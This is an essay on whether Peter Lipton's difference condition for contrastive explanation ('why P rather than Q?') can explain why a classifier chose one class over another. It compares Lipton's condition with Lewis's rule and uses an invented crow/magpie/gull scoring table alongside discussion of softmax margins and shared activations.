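# Lipton's difference condition and the question why a classifier chose one class rather than another

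## What is being asked when someone asks why a classifier chose A rather than B?

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is something that happened. Q, the foil, is an alternative that did not. If someone asks why a train arrived at noon rather than at eleven, a good answer can say that a broken signal held it up for an hour and leave out most of what brought the train to the station, such as the track, the driver and the timetable. Philosophers have written about contrastive questions since the 1970s. In 1990 Peter Lipton proposed a rule for answering them, the difference condition, which says roughly that the answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart on the foil's side. Researchers who try to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems have since borrowed the question, and some have also borrowed the rule. They ask why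 a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gave class A rather than class B. Whether Lipton's rule can help answer this depends on how the classifier works internally and on which of several questions the asker means.

### From an image to a class

An image classifier starts with a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. It passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, using weights fixed by training. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, describe a common design with two parts. An encoder, which can have any number of layers, turns the input into a single list of numbers. A final linear layer has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each weight in a row by the matching number in the list, then adds up the products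 to get that class's score, or logit. The classifier outputs the class with the largest score. A run is one pass from input to output.

Classifiers commonly convert the scores into probabilities as well, by means of a function called softmax:

probability of a class = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and a larger score always gives a larger probability. Picking the class with the largest score therefore gives the same output as picking the class with the largest probability. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) defines the predicted class as the one with the largest probability.

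Softmax discards the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(10), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, conclude that the score of one class does not determine the prediction alone. A score of 4.3 for "crow" wins easily if the highest other score is 0 but loses if it is 6, so an explanation of the 4.3 alone would leave out the prediction's dependence on the other scores.

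The shift does not change the differences between scores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) therefore explains the margin, which is the score of the fact class minus the score of the foil class. Exp(margin) is the probability of the fact divided by the probability of the foil. With a margin of 2, the fact is about 7.4 times as probable as the foil, whatever scores the other classes have.

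### One "why", several foils

Few people who ask "why?" mention a foil. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel showed in 1981 how much can hang on the omission, with a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that is where the money is. As an answer to why he robs banks rather than other establishments, this is perfectly good. The priest, however, wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than leading an honest life, and on that the reply is no help at all. (The line is probably a journalist's invention, as Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports. Snopes quotes Sutton's own autobiography, which gives the credit to "some enterprising reporter". Garfinkel's point survives, since it needs only the question and the two foils.)

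The foil can also concern different parts of the sentence. Tim Miller's survey of the social science of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives three foils for the question why Elizabeth opened the door: she might have left it closed, she might have opened the window instead, or Michael might have opened it. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained either choice.

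Miller also applies this idea to a classifier that labels a picture of a crow. If someone asks simply why it is a crow, one might point to the beak, feathers and wings. But someone who asks why the classifier labelled it a crow rather than a magpie already takes the animal for a bird, and magpies have those features too. The answer needs to mention a difference between the two birds, such as the white in a magpie's plumage. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point with a short biography labelled "dentist", which mentions a speciality in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The word "surgery" should count for a good deal if the foil is "accountant", but for much less if the foil is "surgeon".

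Somebody has to pick the foil, and this is harder than it looks. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the foil people have in mind is usually one particular way for the fact to be false, such as "drank tea", rather than the bare denial "did not drink water". A classifier at least provides a finite list of candidates, but the list can be long. ImageNet-1k, a standard photograph dataset for training and testing image classifiers, has a thousand classes, which leaves 999 foils for every output.

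### An invented bird classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into three classes, crow, magpie and gull, and is given a photograph of a dark bird in a garden. Each feature of the photograph adds a fixed amount to each class's score. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Crow | Magpie | Gull | Crow minus magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Black belly | 1.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
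| Glossy black head | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Short tail | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Garden background | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| **Score** | **4.3** | **2.3** | **0.2** | **2.0** |
| Probability | 0.868 | 0.117 | 0.014 | |
| *White wing patch (absent; would add)* | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The classifier outputs crow with a margin of 2.0 over magpie, which the last column divides among the features. Researchers call such a division an attribution, and a score can be divided in the same way. The two attributions can look very different. The beak contributes the most to the crow score, 2.0 of the 4.3, but nothing to the margin. The black belly contributes the most to the margin, followed by the short tail, which added nothing to the crow score and matters only because it lowered the magpie score. The garden reduces the margin because on balance it favours magpie.

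The beak is an example of the constant shift that Setpal and Liu describe. It adds 2.0 to the score of each class, and removing it leaves scores of 2.3, 0.3 and −1.8, with the same probabilities as before. This holds only because all three classes are birds. If the classifier had a fourth class, squirrel, and a beak added nothing to its score, the beak would matter a great deal to the choice between crow and squirrel.

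Real networks show a similar pattern, though less neatly. Visser and colleagues examined how ResNet-50, a widely used image network, tells beagles from English foxhounds, a pair it often confuses. They broke down the activity in the network's last layer before the scores into ten recurring visual patterns, or "concepts", drawn from the beagle class. They then attributed the margin between the two scores to these concepts. Several concepts raised both scores a lot, so their effects partly cancelled, and one favoured foxhound on balance. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts favoured beagle. The breakdown into concepts loses some information, so Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of their figures more than the exact sizes.

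The bird classifier is linear, so a glossy head adds 0.6 to the magpie score whatever else the picture shows. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe two ways in which a linear approximation of a complex classifier goes wrong. The first is curvature, where the effect of a change depends on its size. In their example, taken from Miller, a person believes that an insect is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told that it has three wings, the person will assume it lost one and still think it is a bee, but if told that it has two, the person may well decide it is a fly. The second is that features depend on one another, so one cannot always give each its own weight. The bird classifier has neither complication, so if Lipton's rule is hard to apply even there, curvature and dependence cannot be the cause.

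### Three questions about one label

With the table in hand, it is possible to separate three questions that "why crow?" can run together.

1. Why did the classifier output crow rather than magpie for this image?
2. Why did it output crow for this image and magpie for that one?
3. Why did it output crow at all?

The first question concerns a single image and a single run. Crow is the fact and magpie is the foil. They exclude each other because the classifier outputs only one class per run. Miller's survey calls this a P-contrast, the question of why an object has property P rather than property Q.

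The second question involves another photograph, identical to the first except that the bird has a white wing patch. The scores are now 3.3 for crow, 4.8 for magpie and 0.7 for gull, so the classifier outputs magpie. Both outputs occurred, in separate runs, and neither excluded the other, so magpie is no longer a foil in the strict sense. Miller calls an actual second case of this sort a surrogate. It is easy to slip from the first question to the second, because comparing two pictures is a convenient way to find out what the classifier responds to. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* describes an earlier method that alters the input image, using a second "distractor" image, until the prediction changes from P to Q. The paper's own method leaves the image unchanged and works with the classes already inside the network. Both methods aim to answer "why P, rather than Q?", but the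 earlier one does so using an input that the classifier did not receive the first time.

The third question names no foil. Everything in the crow column, including the beak, is not enough to answer it, because the column yields only a score, and a score of 4.3 makes crow the output only if the other scores are lower. Setpal and Liu show that the probability of a class follows from its margins over all the others. For the bird in the garden, the margins are 2.0 over magpie and 4.1 over gull, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2.0) + exp(−4.1)) gives 0.868, the figure in the table. In this sense, asking "why crow?" about this kind of classifier already involves magpies and gulls. This is because of softmax and the rule of picking the largest score, and it does not show that every why-question conceals a contrast, a claim on which philosophers disagree.

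In all three cases the explanandum, the thing to be explained, is what the classifier did, not what makes a bird a crow. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that requests for explanation in this field concern either how a trained model works in general or how it behaved in a particular case. A question about one photograph is of the second kind, and an answer based on facts about birds can be wrong. Setpal and Liu report on a ResNet-50 that learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds from photographs in which most of the birds appeared in their usual surroundings. It classified about 98% of ordinary test images correctly, but only about 41%, which is worse than chance, when the images showed waterbirds on land and landbirds by the water. For many of those mistakes, the correct answer to "why waterbird rather than landbird?" would have to mention the water behind the bird, which is no part of what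 makes a bird a waterbird.

The same caution applies to an example in Miller's survey, where the question is why an image was labelled "Beetle" instead of "Spider" and the answer is that the animal in it has six legs. Having six legs does distinguish a beetle from a spider, but it explains the label only if the number of legs, or something in the pixels that goes with it, made a difference to the scores. If the classifier recognised beetles by the leaves they sit on, the label would need a different explanation, even though the beetle has six legs.

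Lipton's rule also requires that the cause one cites have no counterpart on the foil's side, in the history of magpie's not occurring. For the second question, the obvious place to look for a counterpart is the classifier's run on the other photograph. The requirement is harder to apply to the first question, which involves only one photograph and one run, ending in crow. That run did compute a magpie score of 2.3, but the classifier never output magpie, and it is unclear what the history of an output that never came about could be, or which part of the run, if any, could count as that history.

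## What does Lipton's difference condition require?

Any event has far more causes than an explanation could list. David Lewis's 1986 essay *Causal Explanation* gives the example of a car crash. Its causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. These events and the causal relations among them belong to the crash's causal history. Someone who asks why the car crashed doesn't want to hear about the grandmother's birth, so a theory of explanation needs a way to select causes from that history.

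In *Making a Difference*, Lipton suggests that the same cause can satisfy one person and not another because they have different foils in mind. He borrows a case from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which an Indian peasant attributes a famine to drought, while someone at the World Health Organization attributes it to the government's failure to stock enough food. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why India had one when other countries didn't. Features of the causes themselves don't account for this difference, though they may explain why people usually attribute a fire to the spark and don't mention the oxygen it also needed, since the spark is a change and the oxygen was there all along.

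### The wording and its parts

Lipton stated the difference condition in a 1990 article, *Contrastive Explanation*. To explain why P rather than Q, he wrote, we must "cite a causal difference between P and not-Q", which consists of "a cause of P" together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". In his stock example, Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that is a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that difference explains why he, rather than Jones, contracted paresis.

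Smith's syphilis is a cause of his paresis. Requiring a cause excludes differences that had nothing to do with the paresis, such as a difference in the two men's hats. The corresponding event, Jones's catching syphilis, is absent. Had Jones caught it too, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis.

The phrase "the history of not-Q" is easy to misread. Not-Q is Jones's staying free of paresis, and its history is his actual medical history, which a doctor could look up. Q, his contracting the disease, has no actual history because it never happened. The rule therefore compares two actual courses of events. Lipton's later book *Inference to the Best Explanation* replaces "history" with "case", a word that fits the example just as well.

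Taken literally, the wording is too narrow, because it allows an answer to cite something present on the fact's side and missing on the foil's side, but not the reverse. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, imagine twin brothers who go to sea. Roger gets scurvy and Giles doesn't, because Giles has been eating fresh fruit and vegetables and Roger hasn't. The obvious explanation cites something missing from Roger's history, so they add a second clause, which also accepts the absence of an event from the history of P when a corresponding event is present in the history of not-Q. They concede that the change may look "footling and pedantic", but point out that any contrastive question can be reversed. If we can ask why Roger got scurvy when Giles didn't, we can also ask why Giles stayed healthy when Roger didn't, and a presence cited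 in one answer becomes an absence in the other. The bird classifier example also needs the extra clause, since a natural reply to "why crow rather than magpie?" is that the bird has no white wing patch.

### Mill's method of difference

Lipton arrived at the rule through the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which is a way to find causes. The method compares two cases, one where the effect occurs and one where it does not. If the cases share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, we may infer that it is a cause of the effect. Controlled experiments use this method. A doctor who knew nothing about paresis would also be using it if they compared the records of Smith and Jones and found that syphilis was the only plausibly relevant difference.

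The doctor infers a cause from its effect, whereas someone who answers a contrastive question uses a cause to explain an effect. According to Lipton, both look for an earlier difference between the case with the effect and the case without it. The difference condition allows the two cases to be less alike than Mill's method does. Smith and Jones may differ in many other ways, as long as we already know that syphilis causes paresis. We can't use the condition to find out what causes paresis, because it only selects among causes of P that are taken as given.

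The comparison with Mill also helps explain why the foil can be compatible with the fact, even though "rather than" suggests that P and Q could not both have happened. Smith and Jones, for example, could both have had paresis. In other cases the fact and foil are incompatible. Only one runner can win a race outright, and the mercury in a thermometer cannot rise and fall at the same moment. Lipton adds that even when people believe the two are incompatible, their question doesn't usually depend on that belief. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize will not withdraw the question on hearing that the committee sometimes awards two.

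On the simplest account of contrastive explanation, which Lipton associates with Dennis Temple, one explains why P rather than Q by explaining P and noting that P ruled out Q. This account fails when the foil Q is compatible with P, as Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too. The account also does badly with incompatible foils. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does especially well. The altitude explains why he won rather than Christie, who has no such gift, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also an altitude specialist. If explaining Johnson's victory and adding that a race has one winner were enough, the same answer would have to work for both rivals.

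### Lewis's rule and the two invitations

Lewis had proposed a different way of using the foil to select causes. He held that someone who asks why P rather than Q wants information about P's causal history that would not also have applied to Q's history if Q had happened instead. Lipton restates this as a rule to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had occurred.

Lewis's example is his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. If he had gone to Oxford, the Monash invitation would presumably have played no part in getting him there. He also likes places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains. That liking helped bring him to Melbourne, but it would have done as much for a visit to any of the other places, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne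 over them. The rule also lets Lewis say why contrastive questions fail for chance events. If a process is truly random, the other outcome would have had exactly the same history as the actual one, so there is no difference to report. One can still explain the actual outcome on its own by describing its causes.

As Miller (2018) notes, Lewis compares the actual history of P with a hypothetical history of Q, while Lipton compares it with the actual history of not-Q. The two rules often give the same answer. In the altitude case, Lewis's rule works as well as Lipton's, because the altitude would have been a cause of a win by Williams but not of a win by Christie.

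Lipton looked for cases where the two rules give different results, and there are many with compatible foils. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis. Yet it satisfies Lewis's rule, because if Jones had developed paresis, the cause would have been Jones's syphilis and not Smith's. Similarly, if neither India nor Egypt had food reserves, India's lack of them satisfies Lewis's rule but doesn't explain why India rather than Egypt had a famine. When the fact and the foil concern different people or places, hardly any cause of the fact would have been a cause of the foil, so nearly every cause of the fact satisfies Lewis's rule.

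A defender could restrict Lewis's account to incompatible foils, but Lipton argues that it fails for those too. Suppose that Lewis could make only one trip in 1979 and that both Monash and Oxford had invited him. The Monash invitation would not explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford, yet it would pass Lewis's test, because it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

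Restating the rule in terms of types of cause makes it reject too much. The test becomes whether any invitation, rather than this particular letter, would have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. If Lewis goes only where someone invites him, an invitation would have been a cause of that trip, even if in fact only Monash invited him. The repaired rule therefore rejects the Monash invitation when both universities invite him, as it should, but it also rejects it when only Monash does, which was the explanation Lewis started with.

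| Does the Monash invitation explain why he went there rather than to Oxford? | Only Monash invites | Both invite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | Yes | No |
| Lewis's rule, particular causes | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis's rule, types of cause | No | No |
| Difference condition | Yes | No |

The right verdict depends on whether Oxford invited Lewis, and his rule doesn't take this into account. Lewis could object that he wrote about information, and that a history can be described in more than one way, but neither of the obvious descriptions makes the verdict depend on Oxford's invitation. "Monash invited him" would not have applied to a trip to Oxford, whichever universities had invited him, and "his hosts invited him" would have applied either way.

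### What the rule leaves open

In *Making a Difference* (1993), published three years after the rule, Lipton calls the idea too simple as it stands. He lists five difficulties but doesn't try to solve them there.

One problem is that whether a cause has a counterpart depends on how we classify it. The letter from Monash was both an invitation and a letter from Australia. If both universities invited Lewis, the invitation has a counterpart at Oxford but the letter from Australia has none, so classifying it the second way would bring back the mistake that Lipton found in Lewis's account. A related problem is what makes an event "corresponding". Cambridge sent Lewis no invitation, but that absence is no reason to think that the invitation from Monash explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton thinks it is usually clear in practice which absence matters, but he would still like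 a principle for identifying it.

Lipton also asks whether absence is enough, or whether the missing event must also be one that would have caused Q, had Q occurred. Suppose that Oxford sent no invitation, but that Lewis had sworn never to set foot there again. The Monash invitation was a cause of his going to Monash and had no counterpart at Oxford, so it satisfies the 1990 wording. Yet an invitation from Oxford would have made no difference, and his oath looks like the better answer. Lavelle and colleagues have a test for such cases, called difference closure. It makes the history of the fact like that of the foil in the relevant respect and checks whether the foil's outcome follows, and if it doesn't, the explanation was wrong.

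Real cases seldom contain a single difference, and Lipton wonders what to do when several work together or against one another. The bird classifier raises the same problem because the belly, tail and head favoured crow over magpie, while the garden favoured magpie. Even if each of these counts as a causal difference, the rule doesn't settle whether to mention only the largest, or whether to mention the garden at all. The belly was the largest, but without its contribution the margin would fall from 2.0 to 0.5 and the output would still be crow. Magpie would come out ahead, by 0.3, only if we removed the short tail's effect too.

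The remaining difficulty, and the most serious for anyone who wants to apply the rule to a classifier, is that some good explanations have no corresponding event. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer, and no second place where the temperature failed to rise. Lipton gives another example, which he credits to Jonathan Vogel, of a particle that swerved rather than moving in a straight line because it passed through a field. The field made the difference, but there is only one particle on one path, and the foil is what would have happened without the field. Lipton admits that his model, like Mill's method, "only works smoothly where we also have two actual instances".

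Lipton's rule can apply even when the fact and the foil are incompatible. Johnson and Christie could not both have won, but each runner had his own preparation for the race, so the rule applies if Johnson took steroids and Christie didn't. The invitations work in the same way, because each university either wrote to Lewis or did not. Lipton says explicitly that incompatibility isn't what causes the trouble with the mercury. Lavelle and colleagues, however, hold that an incompatible contrast has only one actual causal history, which one must compare with a merely possible history of the foil. That fits the thermometer but not the race, since Christie's training really took place. So a classifier's inability to output both crow and magpie does not decide whether Lipton's rule applies to it. It matters more whether the two classes are like two runners or like two directions in which the mercury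 could have gone.

### Backward counterfactuals

Lipton leaves his list of difficulties unanswered, but he suggests a supplement that might help with the thermometer. It begins with a remark about experiments. When we compare Smith with Jones, we would really like to compare Smith with himself, to learn what would have been different in his past if he had not had paresis. Nobody can observe that, so we use Jones as a surrogate.

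A backward counterfactual concerns what would have been different earlier if something had turned out differently later. Most counterfactuals run forward, such as "If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit", which is plainly true in most situations where someone would say it. It is much less clear whether someone would still have struck the match if it had not lit. The match might have been damp, or nobody might have picked it up.

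Lewis settled such questions with a strict standard reading, on which the past would have been just as it was and a small "miracle", a local breach of the actual laws of nature, would have brought about the different present. Lipton rejects this on two grounds. First, if the world is deterministic, the laws of nature would have been different if anything had gone differently today, which he finds incredible. His second objection, which he credits to Philip Bricker and Vogel, draws on Lewis's own account of explanation. To decide that a love of good company would have been a cause of the trip to Oxford but the Monash invitation would not, Lewis has to imagine a past in which he wrote other letters and booked other tickets. If his past had been exactly the same until a last-minute miracle put him in Oxford, there would be no reason to treat the two causes differently.

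Lipton prefers to keep the laws and let the past vary, so he needs some limit on how it may vary. He suggests that one purpose of a specific foil is to set this limit by narrowing down the alternative. Johnson could lose a race in far more ways than he could lose it to Christie. Garfinkel, who told the story of Willie Sutton, called this a "limited negation". A question with no specific foil is much harder to answer. According to Lavelle and colleagues, Lipton in his 1990 article answers questions of the form "why P rather than not-P?" by looking for an event that is present in the history of P and absent from as many as possible of the histories that would have excluded P. They consider a flagpole that is 12 metres high because the tallest tree at the timber yard was that height. This explains why the pole is no taller, but not why it is no shorter.

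A foil can also hold part of the past fixed. If there had been no famine in India this year, there might have been no drought, or the government might have had more food in store. If we ask why there was a famine this year rather than in earlier years when the reserves were just as low, we hold the low reserves fixed, and only the drought can vary. If we compare India with other countries that suffered the same drought, we hold the drought fixed, and the reserves become the answer. In the case of Smith and Jones, we ask how Smith's past would have differed if he had escaped paresis, holding fixed the ways it resembles Jones's. We can ask this without knowing all the resemblances.

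This gives foils a practical use. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the conditions in the deduction are also needed for the car to run at all, so removing one of them might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves out those conditions and helps him find the fault.

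The same device handles the two invitations. If both universities invited Lewis, the invitation is common to both sides and stays fixed when we imagine him in Oxford, so it cannot have made the difference. The device is less helpful for the thermometer. "Rather than falling" narrows the alternatives, but to fix part of the past we need an instance of the foil whose history overlaps with that of the fact, and the thermometer case has none. Lipton says only that the counterfactual supplement seems promising for the mercury and the particle, and that he cannot develop it there. He also notes that a compatible foil can sometimes specify the counterfactual more precisely than an incompatible one.

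The difference condition doesn't come with a method for building the history of an outcome that didn't happen. Lavelle and colleagues see the need for one and usually start by assuming that things would have gone on much as before. But they find that one still has to choose where the imagined history departs from the actual one. In their example, a phone call about a job interview distracts Clover, so she forgets to put the milk back in the fridge and it goes off. If the imagined history branches off when she leaves the kitchen, the milk went off rather than staying fresh because she left it out. If it branches off before the call, the phone ringing may be the better explanation, though they don't think this makes the first explanation wrong.

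### A shared type of causal process

In *Why P rather than Q? The Curiosities of Fact and Foil* (1994), Eric Barnes placed a different kind of restriction on contrastive questions. He argued that it makes sense to ask why P rather than Q only if P and Q are both possible culminations of a single type of causal process. Smith's paresis and Jones's paresis qualify, since each would be the end of the same kind of illness. So do a trip to Monash and a trip to Oxford, since a scholar's travel plans could lead to either. But it would be bizarre to ask why Lewis went to Monash rather than Jones contracting paresis, even though Lewis did go, Jones did stay healthy, and one could point out that Lewis received an invitation and Jones caught no syphilis. Nothing in Jones's medical history could correspond to an invitation, because the two outcomes don't belong to the same kind of process.

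Barnes's requirement gives some content to the word "corresponding". If two outcomes come from the same type of process, the natural place to look for a cause's counterpart is at the same stage of that process. An invitation from Oxford, for example, would have come at the same stage as the one from Monash. How much this helps depends on how finely one sorts processes into types, because almost any two events come from the same type of process if that type is described loosely enough.

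The outputs "crow" and "magpie" meet the requirement because every run of the bird classifier multiplies, adds and compares in the same way and ends in one of three classes. Both are therefore possible culminations of one type of process. But the mercury's rising and its falling also meet the requirement, and Lipton could find no corresponding event in that case.

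## Does a single run contain a history for the class that was not chosen?

Lipton's rule is about causes and events, so it can apply to a run of a classifier only if the run contains causes and events. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects rather than causal ones. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects the idea that philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to deep networks just as they apply to natural phenomena. If a classifier is a mathematical function, the crow score of 4.3 follows from the features and the weights as 12 follows from multiplying 3 by 4, where 3 and 4 are not earlier events that caused 12.

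This seems right about the function but not about a run, which happens on a particular machine at a particular time. The machine reads the pixels, then multiplies and adds, and if the belly in the photograph had been white, the later numbers would have been different. On a common view of causation, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would also change the second. Jacovi and colleagues use this idea to identify the causes of a classifier's output, and by that standard a run contains many such causes.

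The causes inside a run need not match the causes in the outside world. In a stock philosophical example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, given the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height of the pole. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, however, the length of the shadow does explain the height that the program prints. Buijsman used this case in earlier work, when he still treated explanations of algorithms as causal. The bird classifier also reverses the natural order. The bird has a black belly because it is a crow, and the black belly is part of the reason the classifier output "crow".

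Something like Lipton's rule could still hold even if the mathematical view is right. Lavelle and colleagues mention a more general condition: to explain something is to cite one difference that accounts for another. One difference can account for another by causing it, and mathematical dependence might be a second way. In both cases, we need to find a difference to cite.

### The same events on both sides

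Taken literally, Lipton's condition gives the class that was not chosen no separate history in a single run. P is the classifier's outputting "crow", and not-Q is its not outputting "magpie". Both resulted from the same pixels, the same sums and the same final comparison, so no cause of P is missing from the history of not-Q. A doctor can compare Smith's medical record with Jones's, but here there is only one record to examine.

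The two histories do differ if we count only the events that mattered to each outcome, but the rule then accepts an irrelevant cause. If gull had scored 5, the output would have been gull, which is neither crow nor magpie. The low gull score therefore helped to bring about "crow" but had nothing to do with keeping magpie out. It is a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of not-Q, as the rule requires, yet it doesn't explain why the classifier chose crow rather than magpie.

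### Two scores as two histories

Perhaps the two classes are like Johnson and Christie, whose separate preparations Lipton's rule could compare. The run computes a crow score and a magpie score with separate multiplications. We could treat the first computation as the history of the fact and the second as the history of not-Q. We wouldn't have to imagine the second history, because the classifier actually computed a score of 2.3 for magpie. The method in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* also uses only the one image.

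How magpie got its score of 2.3 only partly explains why it lost, since 2.3 would have beaten a crow score of 1. Christie's time might also have won a different race, but we still cite a difference in how the two men prepared to explain why he lost.

On this reading, each feature of the bird in the garden can appear on the crow side, the magpie side or both.

| Feature | Crow score | Magpie score | Kind of difference | Share of margin over magpie | Share of margin over gull |
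|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | +2.0 | +2.0 | Shared cause | 0 | 0 |
| Black belly | +1.5 | 0 | Raises crow only | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Glossy black head | +1.0 | +0.6 | Difference of degree | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Short tail | 0 | −0.8 | Lowers magpie only | +0.8 | 0 |
| Garden background | −0.2 | +0.5 | Works against crow | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **4.3** | **2.3** | | **2.0** | **4.1** |

The rule is easy to apply to the beak and the belly. The beak has an exact counterpart on the magpie side, so the rule excludes it, as it would exclude an invitation that both universities sent. The belly raised the crow score but not the magpie score, so it is a cause of the fact and has no counterpart.

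The tail contributed nothing to the crow score, so the 1990 wording does not cover it. It is more like a sprained ankle that slowed Christie. The ankle contributed nothing to Johnson's speed, but it helps explain why Johnson won rather than Christie. The second clause that Lavelle and colleagues added to the rule covers both the ankle and the tail.

The glossy head is a harder case because it raised both scores. It therefore has a counterpart, and a rule stated in terms of presence and absence would exclude it, even though it raised the crow score by 0.4 more than the magpie score. Suppose that both universities had invited Lewis but Monash had offered a larger fee. We could still satisfy the rule by describing the cause as "an offer above a certain sum", which only Monash made. We could likewise say that the head added more than 0.6 to crow but not to magpie. This gives the right answer,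 but only because we chose the threshold after looking at both numbers.

The garden also makes a difference, but it lowered the crow score and raised the magpie score, so the classifier output crow in spite of it. The rule rightly doesn't count the garden as a reason for "crow", but then the causes the rule accepts don't add up to the margin. The belly and the tail together contribute 2.3, while the margin is 2.0. The head and the garden, which a strict reading of the rule leaves out, together contribute −0.3.

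With gull as the foil, the sorting changes for the same photograph. The tail now contributes nothing, because it affects neither score. The belly and the head each add to the crow score and take 1.0 off the gull score, so neither has a counterpart any more. Visser and colleagues make similar distinctions for the concepts in their image network. They call an effect shared if it raises both scores, one-sided if it acts on one, and directly contrastive if it supports one class while suppressing the other. By these labels, the head is largely shared evidence when the foil is magpie and directly contrastive when it is gull, which is the kind of dependence on the foil that Lipton wanted.

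### How much of the sorting is arbitrary?

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, raise a difficulty for anyone who relies on the separate scores. If one feature's weight in a linear classifier is increased by the same amount for every class, the result is another constant shift whenever the feature is present. This changes the feature's contribution to each score but not the output or the probabilities.

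Suppose we add 0.8 to what a short tail contributes to each of the three scores. The tail previously only lowered the magpie score, but now it adds 0.8 to crow and gull and nothing to magpie. If we add 1.0 to what a black belly contributes to each score, it raises the crow score by 2.5 and the magpie score by 1.0. Its effects on the two scores then differ only in degree, so a strict reading of Lipton's rule would exclude the most important feature in the picture. Subtracting 0.6 from what a glossy head contributes to each score has the opposite effect, and the head passes the test. None of these changes alters the probabilities for any photograph. The features' contributions to the margin also stay the same, at 1.5 for the belly, 0.8 for the tail and 0.4 for the head.

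A defender of the two-histories reading could reply that the altered classifier is a different machine. Its weights differ, so different events occur in its runs, and two machines can reach the same result in different ways. The difference matters to someone who asks how a particular machine arrived at its scores. But someone who asks why the output was crow rather than magpie would hardly expect the answer to depend on a constant that cancels before the output.

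The problem also arises in practice. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares ways of dividing credit for a language model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). For GPT-2, an early language model, the chosen token's raw score is around −100. A method whose shares must add up to that number would be explaining an arbitrary offset. The paper therefore measures the score against the average score across the vocabulary, or uses the difference between two tokens' scores where there is a natural contrast.

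### One set of activations

In a deep network, the two scores have even less of a separate history. Everything before the last layer happens once, for all the classes together, and ends in a list of numbers called activations, or h for short. With w for a class's row of weights, a dot for multiplying and adding up, and b for a constant that many networks add, the scores and the margin are:

crow score = w(crow) · h + b(crow)

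magpie score = w(magpie) · h + b(magpie)

margin = (w(crow) − w(magpie)) · h + b(crow) − b(magpie)

The same h appears in both scores. Wang and Wang stress that the classes share all the features and weights below the last layer, so a single linear step separates them. If the activations are the causes and only the weights differ, no cause is present for crow and absent for magpie.

The high-altitude race has the same structure. Johnson and Christie ran at the same altitude, so it wasn't a difference between them, but their bodies responded to it differently. Applied strictly, Lipton's rule would require citing something that only Johnson had, perhaps years of training in the mountains. Lewis's rule allows the altitude itself as an explanation. It likewise allows the black belly, which would not have been a cause of "magpie" if the classifier had output that instead.

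Lipton's main objection to Lewis's rule is also much weaker here. His counterexamples involve two events of the same kind, one on each side, such as the letters from Monash and Oxford, and Lewis's rule does not require a check for the second. A run on one photograph contains a single black belly, which feeds into both scores, so there is no second belly to check for. Lewis's rule seems to fit this kind of case better than Lipton's condition.

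The histories do separate at the last layer, where one operation multiplies h by the crow weights and another multiplies it by the magpie weights. But every multiplication on the crow side has a counterpart on the magpie side. A feature that adds nothing to one score, as the belly adds nothing to magpie, is largely an artifact of the invented example, because training seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero. In a real network, most differences are like the head's, which affects both scores but by different amounts. A rule that accepts only causes without a counterpart would therefore exclude almost everything.

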